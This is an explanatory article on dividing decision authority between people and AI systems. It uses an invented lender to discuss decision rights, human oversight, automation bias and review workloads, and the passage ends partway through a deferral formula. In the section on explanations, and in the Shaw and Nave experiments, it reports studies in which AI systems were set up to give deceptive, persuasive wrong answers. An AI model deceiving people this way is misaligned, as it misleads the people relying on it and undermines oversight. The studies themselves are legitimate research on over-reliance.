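# Human-led, balanced and machine-led decisions: how people and AI divide authority and where oversight sits

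## Which parts of a decision a person or a machine can hold

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies make large numbers of similar decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a claim, admit a patient or award a benefit. Many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) in that work. The AI may be a statistical model that turns an application into a risk score, or an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out with software tools. Either way, the organisation has to choose how much of the decision to hand over. In human-led decisions, the machine advises and a person decides every case. In balanced decisions, people and the machine divide up the cases, or the steps within a case. In machine-led decisions, the machine decides and acts while people supervise.

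A decision has parts, and different people or machines can hold them. A bank may let software collect a loan applicant's records and estimate the risk, have a loan officer approve or reject the application, and let software pay out the money. Most disputes about who is in charge of such a process are about one of these parts.

### A lender as an example

An invented lender, with invented figures, illustrates these terms. It decides 10,000 loan applications a month. Working alone, its AI gets 6 percent of them wrong (600) and its human reviewers get 8 percent wrong (800). A decision is wrong if the lender approves someone who will not repay or refuses someone who would have. For simplicity, either mistake costs 500, although a real lender usually loses more on a bad loan than on a lost customer. The reviewers have a total of 520 hours a month, and each hour costs 40.

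On these figures, the AI's mistakes cost 300,000 a month, while the reviewers' mistakes cost 400,000, plus 20,800 in wages. The AI is more accurate on average, but the averages don't show which applications each side gets wrong. The two sets of mistakes might not overlap at all, or all 600 of the AI's might be among the reviewers' 800. If the reviewers judge some of those 600 applications correctly, they can catch some of the AI's mistakes, and the lender has a reason to combine the two.

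Time is the other constraint. If the reviewers divide 520 hours evenly among 10,000 applications, they have just over three minutes for each. The lender's review capacity is the number of applications its reviewers can examine properly in a month, and each arrangement uses that capacity differently.

### From gathering information to acting on it

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales of automation to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment by remote control. A single scale of this kind gives a whole task one level of automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action.

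For the lender, acquiring information means collecting bank statements and credit records. Analysis means using them to estimate how likely the applicant is to default. Selection means deciding whether to approve, refuse, or ask for more documents, and implementation means sending the letter and releasing the money. Each function can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. If the lender automated everything except selection, a reviewer would still decide every application.

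Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge such a mixture mainly by how it affects human performance, and secondarily by how reliable the automation is and how serious its consequences could be. They reasoned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require the operator to coordinate with the machine. A reviewer who used to read bank statements now reads a score and has to work out when to distrust it. This takes a different skill, and the lender cannot assume that reviewers who were good at reading statements have it.

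The four functions leave out the start and end of a decision. Somebody has to define the decision before anyone gathers information, and somebody has to find out how the loan turned out after the money is paid. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), includes these steps by dividing a decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing sets the problem, the constraints and the criteria of success. Acting covers everything from gathering information to executing approved steps, so it contains all four of the older functions. Learning covers monitoring outcomes, accounting for them and updating the system. The three parts draw on academic research into individual judgment, decision processes and organisational design. The briefing also uses about thirty interviews with executives at nine companies to develop a separate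 scheme that sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. It doesn't measure which split between people and AI works better.

Framing is easy to overlook because it often happens once, long before any particular case. At the lender, it includes defining a bad loan and deciding how many the business will tolerate. Framing can also happen unnoticed within a case. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, points out that a decision may look human-led after AI has already set the frame. If the lender's reviewers see only a score and the few facts the software picked to explain it, they still make the choice, but the software has determined what information they base it on.

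### Decision rights, and who answers for the outcome

A decision right is the authority to do one part of a decision. Six of them cover most of what organisations need to allocate:

- The right to propose is the authority to put an option forward, such as a recommendation to refuse. It goes with gathering and analysing information.
- The right to choose settles which option the organisation takes.
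- The right to veto blocks a choice before it takes effect, without putting another in its place.
- The right to carry out turns the choice into action: the letter goes out and the money moves.
- The right to stop halts an action already under way, or shuts down the whole process.
- The right to review afterwards allows someone to examine past decisions, correct them where that is still possible, and call for changes.

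An override combines a veto with a new choice, because a person replaces the machine's recommendation or decision with their own. A reviewer who may only veto can stop a lender from making a loan but cannot grant one that the machine refused.

The idea of dividing these rights between people and computers is older than current AI. Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024), in *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, build on a 1993 definition of "cognitive reapportionment", which means designing an organisation's decision processes so that people, systems and combinations of the two hold the rights in whatever way best uses their cognitive resources. They expect several allocations to exist side by side. People may set the direction while AI handles the details, AI may decide independently while people oversee and review, or each may work on a separate portion and the organisation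 then merges the outputs.

A formal right over a decision means little if its holder cannot use it. Human oversight means people's ability to understand, check, correct or stop a machine's part in decisions, and each of these takes time and information. The lender may give its reviewers a veto over all 10,000 applications, but they will have only about three minutes for each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for any design in which a person's job is to approve an agent's proposed actions, because people who have disengaged approve with less care and sometimes approve things they did not intend to.

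Accountability for an outcome is separate from holding any of the six rights. A machine can propose, choose and carry out a decision, and it can veto one, as a fraud filter does when it blocks a payment that a clerk has authorised. But it cannot explain itself to a regulator as a responsible party or lose its job, so accountability falls to a person or to the organisation. One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026, deploys no agent without a named business owner who is accountable for the agent's outcomes and learning, according to MIT CISR. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciled financial records, while a finance specialist on the AI team looked after it from day to day.

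That arrangement keeps accountability in one place while several people and a program share the rights. It also gives the owners a basis for their answers, because they monitor performance, test accuracy and refine the data. Whether it leads to better decisions is unknown. The briefing relies on an interview with the company's own AI director and on material the company approved.

The reverse case is more worrying. Jadad observes that accountability can look intact because a named person still signs, even when systems and routines that nobody can fully describe have mostly shaped the decision. His paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens, but it could easily happen at the lender. If a reviewer has three minutes to read a recommendation and sign it, the lender can blame that person for decisions they barely influenced.

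### The three models

The models differ in who decides by default and in what the other party may do about the decision. One way to tell which model an organisation uses is to ask what happens to a case if the people do nothing.

In the human-led model, the machine informs or recommends, and a person makes each decision. If the lender's reviewers are absent, applications pile up undecided. In the machine-led model, the machine decides and acts by default, while people set limits, supervise and handle exceptions, which are cases the normal process should not settle. If the reviewers are absent, the machine still grants and refuses loans, and only the exceptions wait. In the balanced model, a stated rule assigns some cases or steps to the machine and others to people. If the reviewers are absent, only the cases or steps assigned to them wait. The lender might let the machine settle the applications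 on which it is confident and leave the rest to reviewers, who could then spend their 520 hours on fewer applications and give each one more time.

| | Human-led | Balanced | Machine-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The machine, to a person | The machine, or the person on cases the rule reserves for people | The machine |
| Who chooses | A person, in every case | Machine or person, as the rule assigns | The machine, within limits people set |
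| Who acts | A person, or the machine on a person's instruction | Whoever chose, or the machine for both | The machine |
| Who can stop it | The person deciding, by withholding the decision | Reviewers on their own cases; managers by suspending the rule | Supervisors, by halting a case or the whole process |
| Who reviews afterwards | People, usually on a sample | People, on both sides of the rule | People, through samples, complaints and exceptions |
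| Where oversight sits | Before each decision | At the rule that shares out cases | Around the whole process |

The bottom row has the largest consequences. Human-led oversight happens case by case, so reviewers' time limits it directly. Under a balanced arrangement, nobody checks the machine's share of applications before the decisions take effect, so much of the protection depends on whether the sharing rule sends the right applications to people. A fault in the rule misdirects every application it affects. Machine-led oversight consists of the limits people set in advance, their monitoring while the system runs and their power to halt it. Writing the sharing rule and the limits is also a decision, made less often, with its own proposer, chooser and reviewer. An organisation can carefully allocate the rights over individual loans and still leave it unclear who may change the rule.

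Balanced and machine-led arrangements differ in degree. Both send some cases to people, but in a balanced arrangement those cases are an ordinary part of the workload and the organisation plans its staffing around them, while in a machine-led one they are exceptions. If a lender's reviewers spend most of their month on "exceptions", the lender has probably moved from a machine-led arrangement to a balanced one without acknowledging the change.

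A single organisation, or even a single decision, can also use more than one model. Jadad applies his categories to a "bounded mandate", meaning one specific decision, task or function. He gives the example of a board that makes the first judgment itself, explores options jointly with an AI and then hands execution to a system that few people can challenge. A bank's small consumer loans may be machine-led while its commercial mortgages are human-led, so it makes little sense to call the whole bank machine-led.

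Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that it is a design decision separate from capability. An agent with excellent test results has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre agent can run unattended on a narrow, simple task. The lender can run its AI in any of the three models, even though the AI makes fewer mistakes than the lender's reviewers.

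### Other names for the same arrangements

The labels human-led, balanced and machine-led are convenient, but no standard defines them. At least four other sets of terms cover many of the same distinctions, and some words change meaning from one set to another.

The best-known terms for dividing a decision between a person and a machine are the "loop" terms, which Bonnie Docherty set out for autonomous weapons in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a person must start the weapon's action. With a human on the loop, a person can abort it. With a human out of the loop, no human action is involved.

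In management research, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019) distinguish three decision-making structures in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*: full delegation to AI, sequential decision making (from AI to human or from human to AI), and aggregated decision making, which combines the decisions of both.

*Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes three modes of collaboration. In the human-centric mode, people keep the primary authority to decide and AI supports them. In the symbiotic mode, people and AI work in a balanced partnership, sharing decisions and continuously exchanging feedback. In the AI-centric mode, the AI leads with minimal human intervention.

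Feng and colleagues name five levels after the user's role and illustrate them with one agent asked to report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The operator plans the work and gets search suggestions and summaries from the agent. The collaborator divides the plan with the agent and can take over its work at any time. The consultant can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take control. The approver hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck or needs a password or consent to a consequential action. The observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

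The closest matches are these:

| Model | Loop term | Decision structure | Collaboration mode | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led | In the loop | AI-to-human sequence, if the person decides every case | Human-centric | Operator |
| Balanced | None | Sequence in either direction, if each side settles part of the matter | Symbiotic | Collaborator |
| Machine-led | On the loop | Full delegation, with supervision added | AI-centric | Consultant or approver |
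| No match among the three | Out of the loop | Aggregated | None | Observer |

The bottom row lists the arrangements that the three models do not cover. One is aggregation. Suppose the lender averaged the machine's score with a reviewer's score on every application and approved everything above a cut-off. Both parties would contribute to each case, but a formula would decide it, whereas in a balanced arrangement a single party decides each case or step. The observer and the out-of-the-loop human are not covered either, because a machine-led arrangement, as defined above, leaves people with exceptions to handle and limits to adjust. The agent that Feng and colleagues place at the observer level accepts no input and works around every obstacle by itself. A lender with only an off-switch would have given up most of what the machine-led column in the earlier table assigns to people.

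When an AI and a person handle applications in sequence, the classification depends on whether the AI decides any of them itself. A lender is human-led if the AI ranks all 10,000 applications and a reviewer decides each one. If the AI discards half and the reviewer decides only the rest, the AI has refused 5,000 people, and the arrangement is balanced even if the lender calls it something else.

Some balanced systems involve less contact between people and AI than the word "symbiotic" suggests. Fragiadakis and colleagues give learning to defer as a key example of the mode, in which developers train a model to recognise its own limits and pass the cases beyond them to people. Each case goes wholly to the model or to a reviewer, so the two may never communicate about it. This arrangement fits the definition of a balanced model better than it fits the description of a close two-way partnership.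 *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) objects that the framework's fixed modes cannot accommodate systems whose mode shifts as tasks and expertise develop. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the categories human-led, balanced and machine-led. At One New Zealand, marketing teams review the customer lists that an agent draws up before a campaign starts, and MIT CISR expects that they may give the agent more autonomy as they gain confidence in it. The category that fits this process now may therefore not fit it later.

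The user roles raise two difficulties. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which can be another AI, so a system may have an attentive "approver" and no human. Their scheme is also designed for an agent doing a job for the person who requested it, whereas the lender's AI assesses a third party, the applicant, who holds none of the six rights.

Level numbers and role names also differ in meaning between scales, so a statement that a system runs "at level 3" must name the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two scales that use the word "consultant" for opposite divisions of authority. Level 2 on the scale of Morris and colleagues is "AI as a consultant", where the machine takes a substantive part only when a person calls on it. Level 3 on the scale of Feng and colleagues is "user as a consultant", where the machine leads and the person advises. *ARC* adopts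 the user roles of Feng and colleagues to grade the risk of agents that companies build for themselves. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines another five levels, numbered from zero, and aligns them with the older scale of Sheridan and Verplank.

"Human-in-the-loop" is the most confusing term because people use it for nearly every arrangement. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses it as another name for the human-centric mode, in which AI is an auxiliary tool. Jadad uses it for the opposite, an AI-dominant arrangement he calls a "Minotaur", in which humans supervise, handle exceptions or keep a formal override. He calls the human-dominant arrangement, with AI in the loop, a "Centaur". MIT CISR uses the phrase for part of a balanced system, reporting that One New Zealand works out which customer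 interactions to automate and which need a human in the loop.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" also has a meaning that has little to do with who decides. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (Vats, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) describes human-in-the-loop methods mainly as part of building a model, with people curating and labelling the examples it learns from. In active learning, for instance, human annotators label the items on which the model's confidence is too low, and developers retrain the model on those labels. This resembles the lender's machine passing hard applications to a reviewer, but the annotator's label is used to train the next version of the model and doesn't decide anyone's application. A company that involved people only in this way could truthfully advertise a human in the loop even if its product decided every live case without human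 help.

The choice of label also affects what an organisation measures. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) separates decision support, where AI recommends and a human decides, from oversight, where AI decides and a human supervises. For decision support, it would prioritise calibration, the quality of overrides and people's sense of agency. For oversight, it would prioritise the share of errors that supervisors detect and how long they can stay attentive. If the lender calls its process human-in-the-loop, it may track the quality of its reviewers' overrides. But if those reviewers actually monitor loans that the machine has already approved, that measure covers only the few cases in which someone intervened and does not show whether anyone was paying attention to the rest.

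## Human-led decisions: the machine advises and a person decides

Suppose a self-employed carpenter applies to the invented lender for a loan. He earns enough, but irregularly, and the AI's estimate of his risk is just above the lender's cut-off. The software recommends refusal, and a reviewer has about three minutes to decide whether to follow that recommendation.

### From the machine's output to the recorded decision

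The AI estimates the probability that the carpenter will default. Software then compares that probability with the cut-off to produce a recommendation, and this step discards information. The person deciding sees the same "refuse" for an applicant who narrowly misses the cut-off and one who misses it by a wide margin, unless the screen also shows the probability.

The screen may also show reasons for the machine's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, showed participants two applicants side by side. The display listed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview result, with plus or minus signs to show how much each had counted for or against them. An overall grade appeared at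 the bottom, above the boxes for the choice.

On a screen like that, the carpenter's income would have a minus sign next to it. His bank statements would show that the uneven payments come from the same few builders every quarter, but the reviewer has to open them to see this. A reviewer who does may conclude that the income is steadier than it looks, override the recommendation and approve the loan. Otherwise, the reviewer will probably refuse it, since everything on the screen favors refusal.

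The lender then records the decision. If the record holds only the word "refused", nobody can tell later whether the reviewer read the file and agreed with the machine or accepted its recommendation without reading. A more useful record would include the score, the recommendation, what the screen showed, which documents the reviewer opened and how long the review took. Even then, the lender will not learn whether it was wrong about the carpenter, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. It finds out about its bad approvals but not most of its bad refusals, so it is hard to score reviewers on ordinary work.

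### What shapes the choice beforehand

The order in which software lists applications affects how people review them. If it ranks them from safest to riskiest and reviewers work down the list, they reach the doubtful cases at the end of the day, with whatever attention they have left. A reviewer who knows that an application ranked near the bottom also expects, before opening it, to find something wrong.

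When an AI filters what a reviewer sees, it can leave out facts as well as whole applications. If it misses a forged bank statement, the screen shows no warning, and a reviewer who has learned to look for warnings sees a clean file. Missing a problem because the machine didn't report it is one form of automation bias. The other is accepting the machine's output without enough checking. Omissions are harder to guard against than bad recommendations because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

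Reviewers are more likely to accept a machine's recommendation when overriding it takes more effort. Letting them accept with one click but requiring a written reason for an override, a rule many managers would think prudent, therefore favours agreement. If a reviewer has three minutes for a case, a minute of typing strongly discourages an override, even a well-founded one. Requiring a sentence of reasons for either decision would remove this bias, but every case would take longer.

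### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the review formula

Over-reliance means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both definitions refer to the correct answer, so a high rate of agreement does not prove over-reliance. A good reviewer nearly always agrees with a machine that is right 94 percent of the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) identifies this as a central obstacle to research on the subject, because following AI advice is usually rational.

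A short formula puts the two failures together. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch and put right, and *o* the share of its correct answers that they wrongly overturn. The final error rate is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first term is the machine's errors that get through, and the second is the correct answers that reviewers spoil.

In this invented example, the lender's AI has an *e* of 6 percent, and its reviewers have a *c* of 40 percent and an *o* of 2 percent. The reviewers catch 240 of the AI's 600 mistakes and miss 360. They also change 188 of its 9,400 correct answers to wrong ones, which brings the total to 548 errors, compared with 600 for the AI alone. The 52 fewer errors save the lender 26,000 a month, while the reviewers cost 20,800.

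The gain is small because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by almost sixteen to one. Each percentage point of *c* removes six errors, and each point of *o* adds 94. With *c* at 40 percent, review adds more errors than it removes once *o* passes about 2.6 percent. The table gives results for several hypothetical kinds of reviewer.

| How the reviewers behave | *c* | *o* | AI errors left | Correct answers spoiled | Total errors |
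|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| The lender's reviewers | 40% | 2% | 360 | 188 | 548 |
| Same catch rate, more false alarms | 40% | 3% | 360 | 282 | 642 |
| Overturn 4 percent of cases at random | 4% | 4% | 576 | 376 | 952 |
| Ignore the AI and decide alone | 92% | 8% | 48 | 752 | 800 |

The last row assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the AI's. Those reviewers catch far more of the machine's errors than any other group in the table and still end up with 800 errors, so a high catch rate on its own is a poor target. The override rate is no better as a measure, because the lender's reviewers overturn 428 cases a month, or 4.3 percent, almost as many as the people who override at random and make 952 errors.

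A better machine also raises the standard reviewers have to meet. If the lender bought a model with a 3 percent error rate and its reviewers kept the same *c* and *o*, they would now add errors overall, raising the total from 300 to 374.

The formula is limited because it weighs all mistakes equally and uses averages, which can hide that some reviewers judge salaried applicants well but carpenters poorly. It also has no term for fairness, even though two processes with the same number of errors can affect very different people.

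### What happens when people review the advice

For the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done sums against the clock and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

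One group of professionals decided without AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians. The warning did not prevent these effects. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

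These professionals often went against the AI's advice, though. Even when its overall grade favoured one applicant by two steps, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI throughout than they did from their own choices, and the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A lender's reviewers may reject a lot of good advice and still let a biased system sway them, so frequent disagreement with the AI doesn't show that they are guarding against its faults.

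The stakes were small. The human resources staff earned about six euros on average, and the bankers earned less. Participants got no feedback on their choices, and in follow-up interviews with 13 of them, people complained about the lack of it. They also asked for better guidance on when to override, and put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

Recent work on language models mostly reports over-reliance. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen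 at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time.

Because the researchers knew which answers were wrong, they could measure rough equivalents of *c* and *o*. In the first experiment, which tested 359 people in a laboratory, those who could use the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they overrode 20.2 percent of its wrong answers and 7.3 percent of its right ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people without it (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

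Some of what Shaw and Nave count as surrender may be ordinary error. The chatbot's wrong answers were tempting ones that many people would have reached unaided, and the data can't distinguish someone who thought hard and made the usual mistake from someone who didn't think. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a cleaner measure of the bad advice's effect, and it is still large. The rates don't carry over to a lender, whose trained reviewers would see a wrong recommendation in 6 cases out of 100 rather than about half. But an *o* of 7.3 percent there would turn 686 correct decisions a month into wrong ones, more than the AI itself gets wrong.

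Advice can also make people less willing to put off a decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. The lender's reviewers can say the equivalent of "I don't know" by asking the applicant for more documents. That might be the best choice in the carpenter's case, but a firm "refuse" on the screen makes reviewers less likely to think of it.

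Even professionals with a strong reason to do well can accept AI output with little scrutiny. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem, knowing that someone would evaluate their performance. Twenty-seven percent handed whole workflows to the AI and accepted the results with little or no editing. The most accurate were the 14 percent who used it only for selected parts of the task. The consultants chose their own way of working, so the careful ones may simply have been better at the problem. The study also shows why acceptance rates mislead, since a consultant who accepts a first draft unread counts the same as one who argues with the AI for an hour before accepting its last draft.

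### Advice before or after the reviewer's own judgement

The lender could hide the machine's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an initial decision. The reviewer would then see the recommendation and make a final decision. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement "human-first" and the usual one, in which the advice arrives with the case, "AI-first".

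Human-first review is attractive because the person reviewing the carpenter's case has no recommendation to rely on and must either read the bank statements or guess. It also gives the lender a record of the reviewer's independent judgment, so the lender can see which decisions the advice changed and in which direction.

The objection to requiring a first judgement is that people grow attached to their first answer. *Thinking Twice* (2026), a study of nudges towards reflection in AI-assisted puzzles, draws on a theory of reasoning in which a person who notices a conflict may either rationalise their initial response or hold it back and look for alternatives, which the theory calls cognitive decoupling. A required first judgement helps if it leads to decoupling, but if it leads to rationalising, a reviewer who started out wrong will find reasons to reject correct advice, and *o* will rise.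 The requirement also takes extra time, because the reviewer has to write down a decision twice.

Cabitza and colleagues compared these arrangements in four medical settings, and human-first was not the most accurate in any of them. AI-first was the most accurate for reading electrocardiograms, at 82 percent. A design they call displacement was the most accurate in the other three settings, at 87 percent on MRI scans, 89 percent on X-rays and 85 percent in endoscopy. They conclude that no single protocol is best everywhere.

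Under displacement, no human reader sees the machine's advice, so none can defer to it. One person reads the case, and the software compares that reading with its own. If they differ, a second person reads the case without communicating with the first, and the majority view stands. For a yes-or-no question, at least one person agrees with every result, because the second reader breaks any tie. Part of the gain may come from the extra human opinion on disputed cases, which the other arrangements don't provide.

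That extra opinion takes time. If the lender's reviewers and its AI made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 1,300 applications a month, and second readings would cut the average time available per reading from 3.1 minutes to under 2.8.

Requiring people to make their own judgement first is one kind of "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) assigned 214 participants to four such designs for work with AI-generated plans and drafts. Some of the prompts were meant to encourage reflection, so they had no right or wrong answer. An organisation that adopts prompts like these may get more thoughtful reviewers, but it can't learn from the reviewers' answers whether they catch errors.

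### When the volume outgrows the reviewers

All of these designs need time, and the lender's 520 hours a month are already thinly spread. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure seems to have made people worse both at correcting a chatbot's wrong answers and at following its right ones. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle caught and corrected only about 6 percent of the wrong answers, about 12 percentage points fewer than without the limit. They followed 67 percent of the right answers, compared with 80 percent without the limit, although running out of time may account for some of that difference.

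Software development provides the best longer-term data. Developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they are merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

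The company reached its target after ten months. The volume of pull requests had grown 3.1 times over its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
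| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if reviewers could examine only a fixed number of changes properly and approved the rest with little scrutiny, although a silent approval may also follow a careful reading, since good code needs no comments. Late in the period, the company also began to accept automated approval for some changes. Those decisions were no longer human-led, but the company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not show the difference.

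It is less clear that any harm followed. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The old reviews may not have been catching much, in which case little was lost, or the damage may be slow to surface. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its AI spending.

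If the lender's workload followed the same path, it would have 31,000 applications and 780 reviewer hours, or a minute and a half for each application. Requiring approval from someone more senior does not solve this. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get more-senior colleagues to approve AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Such a rule brings better judgement to each case, but it sends every case to the people with the least spare time, who may then take the blame for work they had no time to read.

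### Explanations, feedback and planted errors

The evidence that explanations protect against over-reliance is poor, though they are a popular remedy. They are meant to help a reviewer spot bad reasons behind the machine's advice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the reasons shown by the generic AI could include a double plus beside "male" and a double minus beside "female", yet the professionals followed it as readily as the fair AI. No group saw the grades without reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

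*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) compared AI advice with and without explanations. Participants judged news headlines or trivia statements with help from an AI that either just labelled them true or false or also gave a reason. Deceptive systems that gave explanations convinced people more than honest ones did, and could amplify belief in misinformation. Similarly, Candelon and colleagues found that some consultants who asked the AI to check its own work accepted a wrong answer because the justification was so confident. An explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right. It helps when the reviewer has time to check it against something the machine didn't write, such as the carpenter's bank statements.

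Rewards combined with feedback have better support. In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. This group overrode 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0 percent in the control group. It also overrode only 7.8 percent of the right answers, against 12.4 percent in the control group. If the treatment had just made people suspicious, they would have overridden more of both. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and the group still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

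That kind of feedback is hard to give in ordinary work. Nobody can tell a loan reviewer on the spot whether a decision was right, and in some fields nobody knows even later. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that people often lack a stable idea of the correct, unbiased outcome, for instance when they disagree about what fairness in hiring requires. This makes it hard to prove that a machine has unduly influenced a reviewer, and according to the paper, expert testimony is the only viable way to do so for now.

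The lender can avoid this problem by planting errors in cases that have a right answer. It could take old loans whose outcome it knows, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and add them to the queue unmarked. The share that reviewers catch estimates *c*, and the lender can tell them the result immediately. Shaw and Nave in effect ran this kind of test with their chatbot.

The lender can measure *c* with a manageable number of planted errors. If it planted 100 in a month, they would take about five hours to review, and a result of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. Measuring *o* the same way is much harder because the rates that matter are so small. With 1,000 planted cases in which the recommendation was correct, a result of 2 percent would have a margin of nearly 0.9 points, too wide to tell whether *o* is above or below the 2.6 percent at which review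 starts to do harm. The lender would do better to have experienced staff re-examine the 428 overrides its reviewers make each month and judge how many were mistaken.

Planted cases have their own weaknesses. Invented errors may be cruder than real ones and easier to spot, which would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. Cases drawn from old loans leave out the applicants the lender rejected. And if planted errors are much more common than natural ones, reviewers may become warier of everything, which would raise both *c* and *o* and so alter the behavior being measured. Planted cases have been used to measure *c* in the laboratory, but an experiment with seven puzzles per person cannot show whether they keep reviewers alert through months of routine work.

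## Balanced decisions: cases and steps are shared out

In a balanced arrangement, people let the AI make some decisions alone so that they have time to make the others properly. The invented lender's reviewers, for example, have about three minutes per application if they read all 10,000. If the AI decided 8,000 of them alone, the reviewers would have more than fifteen minutes for each of the remaining 2,000.

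An organisation can divide decisions by case, with the machine deciding some applications and people deciding the rest, or by step, with each deciding a different part of the same case. A person and a machine can also work on one task together, passing the lead between them. All of these arrangements need a rule about who decides what. Whoever can change that rule affects more applicants than any single reviewer does, so oversight has to start with the rule.

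### When to pass a case to a person

In deferral, the machine follows a rule for when to pass a case to a person instead of deciding it. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, traces the idea to Chow's "reject option". The simplest version assigns a penalty of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed amount in between to declining. Without a penalty for declining, a model could avoid every error by never answering. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is to decline whenever the chance of error exceeds the penalty for declining.

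For the lender, the cost of declining isn't fixed, because a person then decides the application and may also get it wrong. Let *m* be the machine's chance of error on a case and *h* the person's chance of error on the same case. Let *L* be the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. Leaving the case with the machine has an expected cost of *mL*, and passing it on has an expected cost of *hL* + *r*. The lender should therefore pass it on when

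*mL* > *hL* + *r*, or equivalently *m* − *h* > *r*/*L*

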